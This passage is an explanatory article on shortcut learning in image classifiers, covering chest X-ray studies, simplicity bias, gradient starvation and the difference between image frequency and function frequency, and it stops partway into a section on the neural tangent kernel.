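# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and the pull of simple, low-frequency cues

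## What a shortcut is and what frequency means in an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "frog", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn a decision rule from thousands of pictures that people have labelled. Shortcut learning occurs when that rule relies on the wrong cue. A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict its label, whether or not it belongs to the object. The outline of a cow is a cue for "cow", and so is the grass under it. A network that depended on the grass would do well on photographs of pastures and badly on a cow on a beach.

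### The hospital as a cue for pneumonia

Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They trained a network on the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

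Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so knowing the hospital helped a great deal in predicting the label. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that rule is useless, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. A second network correctly identified the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital without it. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

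The network's score of 0.815 at Indiana is about the same as its score within Mount Sinai, so the main problem with this comparison is that 0.931 overstated the network's performance. A controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues comes closer to showing a real drop in performance. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new images from those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the score at Indiana fell to 0.641. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap, so the size of the drop there is uncertain. But the resulting gap between the training hospitals and Indiana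 is much larger than chance would explain.

The same problem was worse in the COVID-19 training sets that several groups built, where every positive X-ray came from one collection and every negative X-ray from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on outside data. When they swapped the small "left" and "right" markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy, because it ties the prediction to one cue.

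Work since then finds the problem in many chest X-ray models, though not in every medical task. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on whole X-rays from a Spanish collection, then tested them on images with parts blacked out. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Some of this is legitimate, since an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs and fluid collects around them. The result is harder to justify for pneumonia, yet networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle containing the lungs blacked out still detected it with an AUC of at least 0.74. The same procedure gave more reassuring results on eye photographs. Networks could hardly detect glaucoma without the optic disc, the structure that doctors examine (AUC of 0.58 or lower), and did best with the disc alone (AUC of 0.78).

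Larger and newer models can also learn shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease finding to a healthy X-ray. Every model they tested, including two recent foundation models (models trained on broad data for many tasks), also changed its predictions for other findings. Part of that change was correct, because the generator often added an enlarged heart that the researchers had not requested.

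### Shortcuts and overfitting

Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the image collection set aside before training. This is an in-distribution test because the test images come from the same source as the training images and share their regularities, including the accidental ones. An out-of-distribution test uses images from a source that differs systematically, such as another hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails out of distribution, where the intended rule would still work.

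Their example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matches shape, its accuracy falls to chance because it learned only position. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and no in-distribution test can show which one a network has learned.

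| Decision rule | Stars and moons | Training images | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Look at the position | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended | Look at the shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

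Overfitting is therefore a different fault with a simpler remedy. A network that has memorised its training images does badly on the images its developers set aside, and they can stop training earlier or collect more images. Zech and colleagues did stop early, and they reported every score on images the network had never seen. The pneumonia network generalised well to new patients from the same two hospitals.

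The definition is harder to apply than the table suggests, because an outside test exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops predicting the label there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, just as well in outside data, so a rule that relied on either could pass an external test. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a similar case, and they are easier to see than the collapse. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a 2020 result in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was present and 0.770 when it was not. Their own test of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. But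 their drain labels were unreliable. Of the five images they checked by eye, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

Not every change in performance at a new hospital points to a shortcut. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on images from NIH and tested it on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Its average AUC over the findings the sites shared fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label. The network still ranked patients well at the new sites, but the cut-off scores set at NIH no longer worked. With them, it caught 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and 0.8% at Stanford. Heat maps of the regions behind each prediction, a common safeguard against shortcuts, were of almost no use in spotting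 the errors. Adding them to the network's own confidence never raised the AUC for error detection by more than 0.011.

### How training finds a rule

The network receives a digital image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour. A series of layers multiplies and adds these numbers using adjustable values called parameters. DenseNet-121, the design used in most of the X-ray studies above, has about seven million parameters. Its second-to-last stage produces 1,024 numbers, called features, which summarise the image. The last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the features, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

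Training adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the labels. In the notation of Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, it looks for

θ* = arg min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>),

where x<sub>i</sub> is an image, y<sub>i</sub> its label, f<sub>θ</sub> the network with parameters θ, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3. Gradient descent then does the adjusting: it calculates for every parameter which direction of change would lower the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats this with the next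 batch of images.

The formula does not refer to the objects in the images, such as lungs or frogs, so the network can use any cue that lowers the sum. An unwanted cue can be much easier to extract than the wanted one. In 2024, *Drop the shortcuts* reported that a network detected patients' race from medical images with an AUC of 0.948, against 0.744 for the radiological findings it was supposed to detect.

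### Spatial frequency, filters and colour

Some cues, such as the metal token, are objects that a person can point to. Others spread across the whole picture, and spatial frequency is the standard way to describe them. It measures how quickly brightness or colour changes from one place in the image to the next. A row of eight pixels, with brightness on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), is enough to show the idea:

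| Row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Constant | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Slow ramp | 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140 |
| Alternating | 90, 110, 90, 110, 90, 110, 90, 110 |
| Ramp plus alternation | 60, 90, 80, 110, 100, 130, 120, 150 |

The constant row has zero frequency, and the ramp is mostly low frequency. The alternating row has the highest frequency possible in a row of pixels, since a full cycle of light and dark needs at least two pixels. The last row combines the ramp and the alternation, and most real images are similar mixtures of low and high frequencies.

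The Fourier transform separates such mixtures by rewriting a row of pixels as a sum of waves and giving the strength and starting point of each. For eight pixels, the waves complete zero, one, two, three or four cycles across the row. Adding them restores the row exactly. The alternating row, for instance, is an average of 100 plus a four-cycle wave of strength 10. The cosine transform, on which JPEG compression relies, instead uses eight cosine patterns that run from zero to seven half-cycles. It suits smooth shading better because the Fourier transform treats the row as a loop and needs fast waves to build the jump from 140 back to 70. The one-cycle Fourier wave captures only about 65% of the ramp's variation (in squared deviations from the average), while the half-cycle cosine pattern captures about 99%. In a full image, the patterns are stripes or checks that vary both across and down.

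A low-pass filter keeps the slow patterns and weakens or removes the fast ones. Averaging each pixel in the last row of the table with its right-hand neighbour gives 75, 85, 95, 105, 115, 125, 135, which keeps the ramp and removes the alternation. On a photograph, this kind of filter causes blur. A high-pass filter does the reverse. Taking half the difference between each pixel and its neighbour gives 15, −5, 15, −5 and so on, which keeps the full alternation and reduces the ramp to a constant 5. On a photograph, this leaves edges and fine texture.

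A pattern's frequency does not depend on its strength. A faint tint over a whole picture, even an invisible one, has zero or very low frequency, while a bold black-and-white weave has high frequency. Frequency in this sense is also a property of the image alone, unlike the "frequency" in spectral bias, which describes how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes.

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue channels, each with its own low and high frequencies. Conversion to grayscale usually replaces the three values of a pixel with 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the red channel of a picture is raised by 8 levels everywhere and the green is lowered by 4, this weighted sum changes by less than a twentieth of one level. Grayscale conversion therefore removes the tint, while a low-pass filter would leave it untouched.

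Medical image collections contain cues at both ends of the frequency scale. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) randomly shuffled the pixels of each X-ray. This destroys every edge and texture but preserves the set of brightness values, including their average, which is the zero-frequency part of the image. Networks trained on shuffled images from large chest X-ray collections still reached AUCs between 0.57 and 0.68, and 0.80 on a COVID-19 collection. On shuffled X-rays from other sources, their AUCs fell to between 0.45 and 0.53, close to chance, so the cues in the brightness values were specific to the original collection. Sharpness, by contrast, depends on high frequencies. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast each separated COVID-19 cases from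 the rest in COVIDx, a public X-ray collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

### CIFAR-10 and unlearnable examples

Hospital images make it hard to isolate a cue, because scanners, patients and labels all change together from one site to the next. Much of the research on why networks prefer certain cues therefore uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers over the three colour channels, so training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained 490 networks on clean and altered versions of CIFAR-10 for a single comparison.

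Their altered versions were unlearnable examples, which are training images with a small added perturbation, nearly invisible to a person, that makes a network trained on them fail on clean images. They are useful for studying shortcuts because the researcher knows exactly which cue was added and has the same images without it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which lacks the cue, then serves as an out-of-distribution test.

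## Why training settles on the easiest cue

In an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10, the frog in an image and the perturbation deliberately added to it both predict the label "frog". A network could use both, but gradient descent tends to make it rely mostly on one. A model with two weights can show why.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two cues, x<sub>1</sub> = 3y and x<sub>2</sub> = y. Both cues predict the label perfectly and differ only in size. The model computes the score w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and predicts the label from its sign. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, m = 3w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label.

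The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is L = log(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). With step size η, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw<sub>1</sub> = 3η / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>) and Δw<sub>2</sub> = η / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>).

The change in w<sub>1</sub> is always three times the change in w<sub>2</sub>, so if both weights start at zero, w<sub>1</sub> stays three times as large as w<sub>2</sub>. The larger cue's value is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the margin as the smaller cue, or 90% of the total, throughout training.

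Both changes contain the factor 1 / (1 + e<sup>m</sup>). It is close to its maximum of 1 for an example that the model gets badly wrong, and it shrinks quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | Gradient factor | Contribution of the larger cue | Contribution of the smaller cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of maximum | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

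At a margin of 5, the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and learning has almost stopped. The smaller cue has contributed only 0.5 to that margin. If it had been the only cue, the model would have reached a margin of about 2.6 in the same training time, so the larger cue has reduced the smaller cue's weight by about four-fifths. Raising the smaller cue's contribution from 0.5 to 1 would require a training run about 145 times as long.

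If the larger cue is reversed at test time, so that x<sub>1</sub> = −3y, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 98%. A model trained on the smaller cue alone would have answered correctly. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, a planted cue is missing rather than reversed. If the larger cue were missing in this example, the model would still be right, but with a margin of only 0.5, so a little noise could change its answer.

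### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one cue quickly, fits the training examples with it, and is left with too little gradient to learn the others. The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent cues slow the learning of rarer ones.

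The formal definition concerns the end of training. Cue A starves cue B if making A stronger lowers the trained network's response to B. In symbols, dz<sub>B</sub>\*/d(s<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>) < 0, where s<sub>A</sub> is the strength of A and z<sub>B</sub>\* is the final response to B. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that a stronger cue starves a weaker one under these assumptions:

- The network is so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its parameters during training. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime.
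- There are two classes, and the loss is cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights.
- The two cues differ in strength and partly share the same training examples.

The theorem is about mathematical directions in the network's parameters, and "cue" is only a loose word for them. A direction need not match anything a person would name, such as colour or shape. Two cues that always point to the same label in training, like those in the worked example, would count as a single direction.

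The experiments go beyond these assumptions. In one, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser or adding standard regularisers did not restore the curve.

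Another experiment used Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained on grayscale images reached 73.0%. This clearly shows a shortcut, but it is weak evidence for starvation because colour was the more reliable cue in training. A quarter of the labels were wrong by design, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Even an ideal classifier would have followed the colour whenever the two cues disagreed in the training data.

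Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, which stops one cue from pushing the scores so high that the gradient disappears. Test accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, but it also learned the shape, so the information about shape had been available in the training set. However, they tuned the penalty using the test images, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

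They also tried a variant on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The variant raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%.

### Simple cues that shut out complex ones

The cues in the worked example differ in size but are equally simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) compared cues of different complexity. They defined one cue as simpler than another if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest cue that fits the labels and to neglect more complex ones.

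Each example in one synthetic dataset consisted of 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The simplest was a linear cue, which was between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. The other 49 were five-slab cues, in which the classes alternate across five slabs of the number line. The class changes four times, so separating the classes takes four cuts.

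To find out which cues a network used, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the AUC to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling all the slab cues at once left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's scores. (They calculated AUC from precision and recall, but because the classes were balanced, 0.5 still means guessing and 1.0 still means perfect separation.) When the researchers removed the linear cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. Even when the data contained 249 complex cues and one simple cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one.

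Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, one linear cue and one three-slab cue. In a three-slab cue, one class sits at 0 and the other is split between −1 and 1. If the split is even, the cue has the same average value in both classes, so early in training its effects on any one weight nearly cancel. The linear cue changes the weights in a consistent direction from the first step. The network classifies almost every example correctly before it could have combined several units to read the slabs. The proof holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower in the linear cue than in the three-slab cue.

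They then built a dataset from real images by joining handwritten digits from MNIST to photographs from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with an automobile, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the CIFAR halves among the pictures did not change their accuracy, although a network trained on those halves alone reached 95.4%. A network that relies only on the digit would classify a truck joined to a zero as an automobile.

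The digit was also slightly more predictive than the photograph, so preferring it was not a mistake on this data. But in another of their synthetic experiments, the simpler, linear cue could predict the label for only 95% of examples, while each of the seven-slab cues was perfect. Networks trained without the linear cue reached 100% accuracy on the test set. Adding the cue lowered this to between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling it reduced accuracy to chance. These networks had a training accuracy of 98.4% or higher, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the linear cue could not predict instead of learning the slabs. Simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even on an in-distribution test, and an extensive search over training settings did not prevent it.

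A similar loss occurs with some real images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples and textiles. Removing a few low-frequency components from both the training and the test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

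The definition is harder to extend to photographs, because counting straight pieces works for a list of numbers but has no obvious equivalent for the outline of a frog. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) said that researchers used artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition, and offered a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no agreed formal definition of a shortcut cue.

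### When an easier cue beats a better one

Whether a network uses a cue depends partly on the cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested what happens when the two conflict in *What shapes feature representations?*

The network's inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a weighted sum of the digits could detect. The other half carried a hard cue based on an exclusive-or, a comparison between digits in which no single digit is informative by itself. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy cue's accuracy from 50% to 100%. When the easy cue was close to chance, the network relied on the hard one. By 80%, it relied more on the easy cue, even though the hard cue was still more accurate.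 The training set had only 256 examples, so the exact point where the network switched may not carry over to other tasks.

Networks trained on pictures of coloured, textured shapes relied on colour over shape, and shape over texture, when two of these properties predicted the label equally well. This ranking matched how easily a linear classifier could read each property from an untrained network with random weights. In one of the two network designs, training on images where colour and shape both predicted the label left shape harder to read than it had been before training. The ranking depends on the images, though. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify by texture rather than shape.

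Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, controlled predictivity and availability separately. They generated two noisy cues, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was less reliable but larger. Using a less reliable cue is sometimes correct, so they defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut cue minus that of the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. Networks preferred the larger cue when both were equally predictive, and if the difference in size was great enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut cue was 64 times larger and right 85% of the time, deeper networks showed more bias.

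Linear models showed little bias, whereas the linear model in the worked example took 90% of its margin from the larger cue. The results differ because the cues in the worked example always match the label, so the gradient fades while the weights still reflect the cues' sizes. A noisy cue is wrong on some examples, and those examples keep a high loss. Their gradient continues to adjust the weights until the model reaches the best balance, in which a small cue receives a larger weight to make up for its size. The unlearnable examples in CIFAR-10 are closer to the worked example, because the planted cue can fit the training labels almost perfectly.

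Networks with nonlinear units remained biased even with noisy cues. Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide two-layer networks with ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>1</sub> > a<sub>2</sub>μ<sub>2</sub>,

where a is a cue's size and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in units of the cue's spread. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 60% of the time has μ = 0.25. By this formula, the 60% cue would dominate if it were a little more than five times as large. The analysis assumes very little noise and simplifies the ReLU network's equations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. It is better evidence for the direction of the bias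 than for its size.

A cue can be more available because it covers more of the image. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and each shape's colour partly predicted the label. ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. The researchers found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell by far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

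However, a cue can be easy to learn even when it covers very little of the image. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.01% to 15.56%, where guessing would give 10%. The pixel covers less than a thousandth of the image, but it has an extreme colour and almost never varies within a class. A cue's size, in the sense of the worked example, therefore depends on how strongly and consistently it changes the input, as well as on how much of the image it covers.

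### Architecture or training

In the worked example, the cause is gradient descent and the loss, and many researchers have explained simplicity bias this way. Evidence from untrained networks suggests that the bias exists before training. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the architecture alone could account for it. The paper builds on *Neural Redshift* (Teney and others, 2024), which traced much of the bias to ReLUs. In this research, simplicity bias means a preference for simple functions from inputs to outputs, which is broader than a preference for simple cues.

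Two findings fit this view. Hermann and Lampinen could predict which cue a network would rely on after training by measuring how well a linear classifier could decode each cue from the untrained network. Hermann and colleagues increased the bias toward easy cues by replacing linear units with nonlinear ones while keeping the data and initial weights the same.

The two explanations are compatible. The architecture affects how easy each cue is to read at the start, and gradient descent can then enlarge the difference. In the worked example, it turned a 3 to 1 ratio in size into a 9 to 1 ratio in contribution. The one-pixel experiment shows how training can stop short of a better rule. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on clean images still classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly, so some parameters work for both sets. A network trained on the altered images reached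 90% training accuracy with its parameters much closer to their starting values, and did not find the better solution. Further training on the altered images ruined even a network already trained on clean images.

### When simplicity bias helps

Simplicity bias is also a common explanation for why neural networks generalise. A large network has enough parameters to memorise its training set, including the noise, but a preference for simple rules makes it more likely to find one that holds for new images. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argued that gradient starvation, which leaves weaker cues unlearned, protects a network from overfitting if the strongest cues are also valid in the test data.

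Teney and colleagues tested how much bias is desirable by learning the network's activation function from each dataset instead of using the usual ReLU. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. They measured complexity by how much the network's output rose and fell along a straight line between two training examples.

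For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. Accuracy barely changed on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. But when networks had to predict the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing among labels, the new functions clearly improved accuracy and produced more complex networks. They also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees across 16 tabular datasets.

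This is good evidence that the usual amount of simplicity bias suits standard image benchmarks, at least for the small networks in the study. But these benchmarks draw their test images from the same distribution as the training images, where a shortcut works by definition. In separate experiments on shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues found that different activation functions could steer a network towards different cues, so the best function depends on which cue the developer wants the network to use. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that even with a balanced dataset and no obvious shortcut, the bias hurt performance on some groups of images because they were more complex for the model than others.

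Results from larger models complicate the claim that a stronger simplicity bias worsens performance outside the training distribution. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in versions of CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. After further training on specific tasks, models with a stronger bias did better on out-of-distribution tests, including one with photographs from wildlife cameras. Models with a weaker bias better resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to cause a wrong answer. Shah and colleagues had suggested that simplicity bias could explain failures of both kinds, but the two studies measured simplicity differently. Chang and colleagues called a model simpler if it was more sensitive to low than to high spatial frequencies in the image, whereas Shah and colleagues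 counted the straight pieces in a decision boundary.

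## Two meanings of low frequency

These two measures of simplicity, one for decision rules and one for image patterns, correspond to two claims that people often run together when they say that neural networks learn low frequencies first:

- The function claim is that networks fit functions that vary slowly with their input before functions that vary quickly. This tendency is spectral bias, also called the frequency principle.
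- The image claim is that networks use smooth patterns across the pixels before fine ones.

Experiments and theory strongly support the function claim. The image claim does not follow from the function claim, and the best argument for the image claim depends on an additional fact about photographs.

### Function frequency and image frequency

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguished the two meanings in *Frequency Principle*. They called spatial frequency "image frequency" and stated that the word "frequency" in their paper did not refer to it. They studied response frequency, or function frequency, which describes the mapping from pixel values to labels. For example, a network that tells a handwritten 0 from a 1 turns 784 pixel values into one number. If a small change in a pixel's brightness can change that number a lot, the mapping has a high function frequency.

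Four rules for classifying a row of eight pixels show that the two frequencies are independent. Two of the rules read the row's average brightness, and two read the strength of its light-dark alternation:

| | Average brightness (lowest image frequency) | Alternation (highest image frequency) |
|---|---|---|
| Low function frequency | "A" if the average is above 100 | "A" if the strength is above 10 |
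| High function frequency | "A" if the average rounds to an even number | "A" if the strength rounds to an even number |

The output of each rule in the top row changes once, while the output of each rule in the bottom row changes at every level. Spectral bias favours the top row over the bottom but does not favour the left column over the right.

In some tasks the two meanings coincide. *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by Fourier analysis* (2018) trained a network to take a position in a photograph and output the grey level there. The function it had to learn was therefore the picture itself, and the network reproduced the coarse shading before the fine detail. A classifier receives pixel values instead of positions, so this result does not carry over to classifiers.

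Later papers sometimes move from one meaning to the other. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) defined both kinds of frequency but described a frequency principle for each. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) started from the result about functions and ran experiments on bands of image frequencies.

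### Evidence that networks fit slow functions first

The standard experiment comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, on 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The target was a sum of ten sine waves that completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that range. The network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last. In a second version, the strength of the waves rose from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest, and the order stayed the same, so the network was not simply fitting the largest part of the target first.

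They then shifted the trained network's parameters by small random amounts. The fast waves in its output deteriorated much more than the slow ones, which suggests that fast waves need many parameters to be set precisely relative to one another. This fits the view that the architecture favours simple functions before training.

Measuring function frequency directly is impractical for images, because the Fourier transform would have to cover hundreds or thousands of input dimensions. Rahaman and colleagues instead took two classes of MNIST digits and added a wave, sin(k‖x‖), to the labels, where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the image's pixel values and k sets the function frequency. When k was low, the network fitted the wave early, which worsened its best performance on the true labels. When k was high, the error on the true labels fell and then rose, because the network learned the digits before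 the wave.

Xu and colleagues used two other methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one, they arranged the images along the direction in which they differ most and took the Fourier transform of the labels along that line. In the other, they replaced each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, using pixel distance to measure nearness. They treated this average as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. The networks, which included the 16-layer image classifier VGG16, fitted the low-frequency part first in both tests.

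*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in more modern CIFAR-10 classifiers as well. The networks fitted label noise that varied slowly almost immediately, but never fitted the fastest-varying noise in 250 passes through the data. The researchers also blended pairs of test images in small steps and recorded how the output changed. As training continued, the output came to vary faster between images of different classes but more smoothly between images of the same class. This difference was larger in the more accurate classifiers, which had sharp boundaries between classes and behaved smoothly within them.

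Function frequency also helps explain why some cues in earlier experiments were difficult. The parity function multiplies a string of inputs, each +1 or −1, so changing any one input reverses the answer. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible strings of ten inputs, and it generalised badly. Sparse samples of a high-frequency function can look like samples of a low-frequency one, an effect called aliasing. The network learned the low-frequency function instead of parity. The exclusive-or in Hermann and Lampinen's hard cue is parity with two inputs. Shah and colleagues' five-slab cue also needs a higher-frequency function than their linear cue, because the class changes four times instead of once.

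Photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the shape of that part can affect how hard a function is to learn. Rahaman and colleagues found that rapidly varying functions become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated curve or surface within the input space. On a winding curve, the label can alternate rapidly from one point to the next while the function that produces it varies slowly in the surrounding space. So how often a label changes along a set of images is an imperfect guide to how hard the label is to learn.

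### The neural tangent kernel

The usual explanation starts from how training on one image affects the network's output on another. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect:

κ(x, x′) = Σ<sub>p</sub> (∂f(x)/∂θ<sub>p</sub>) (∂f(x′)/∂θ<sub>p</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the parameters θ<sub>p</sub>. If κ is large and positive, a gradient step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. In a very wide network with suitable initial weights, the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes the whole process predictable.

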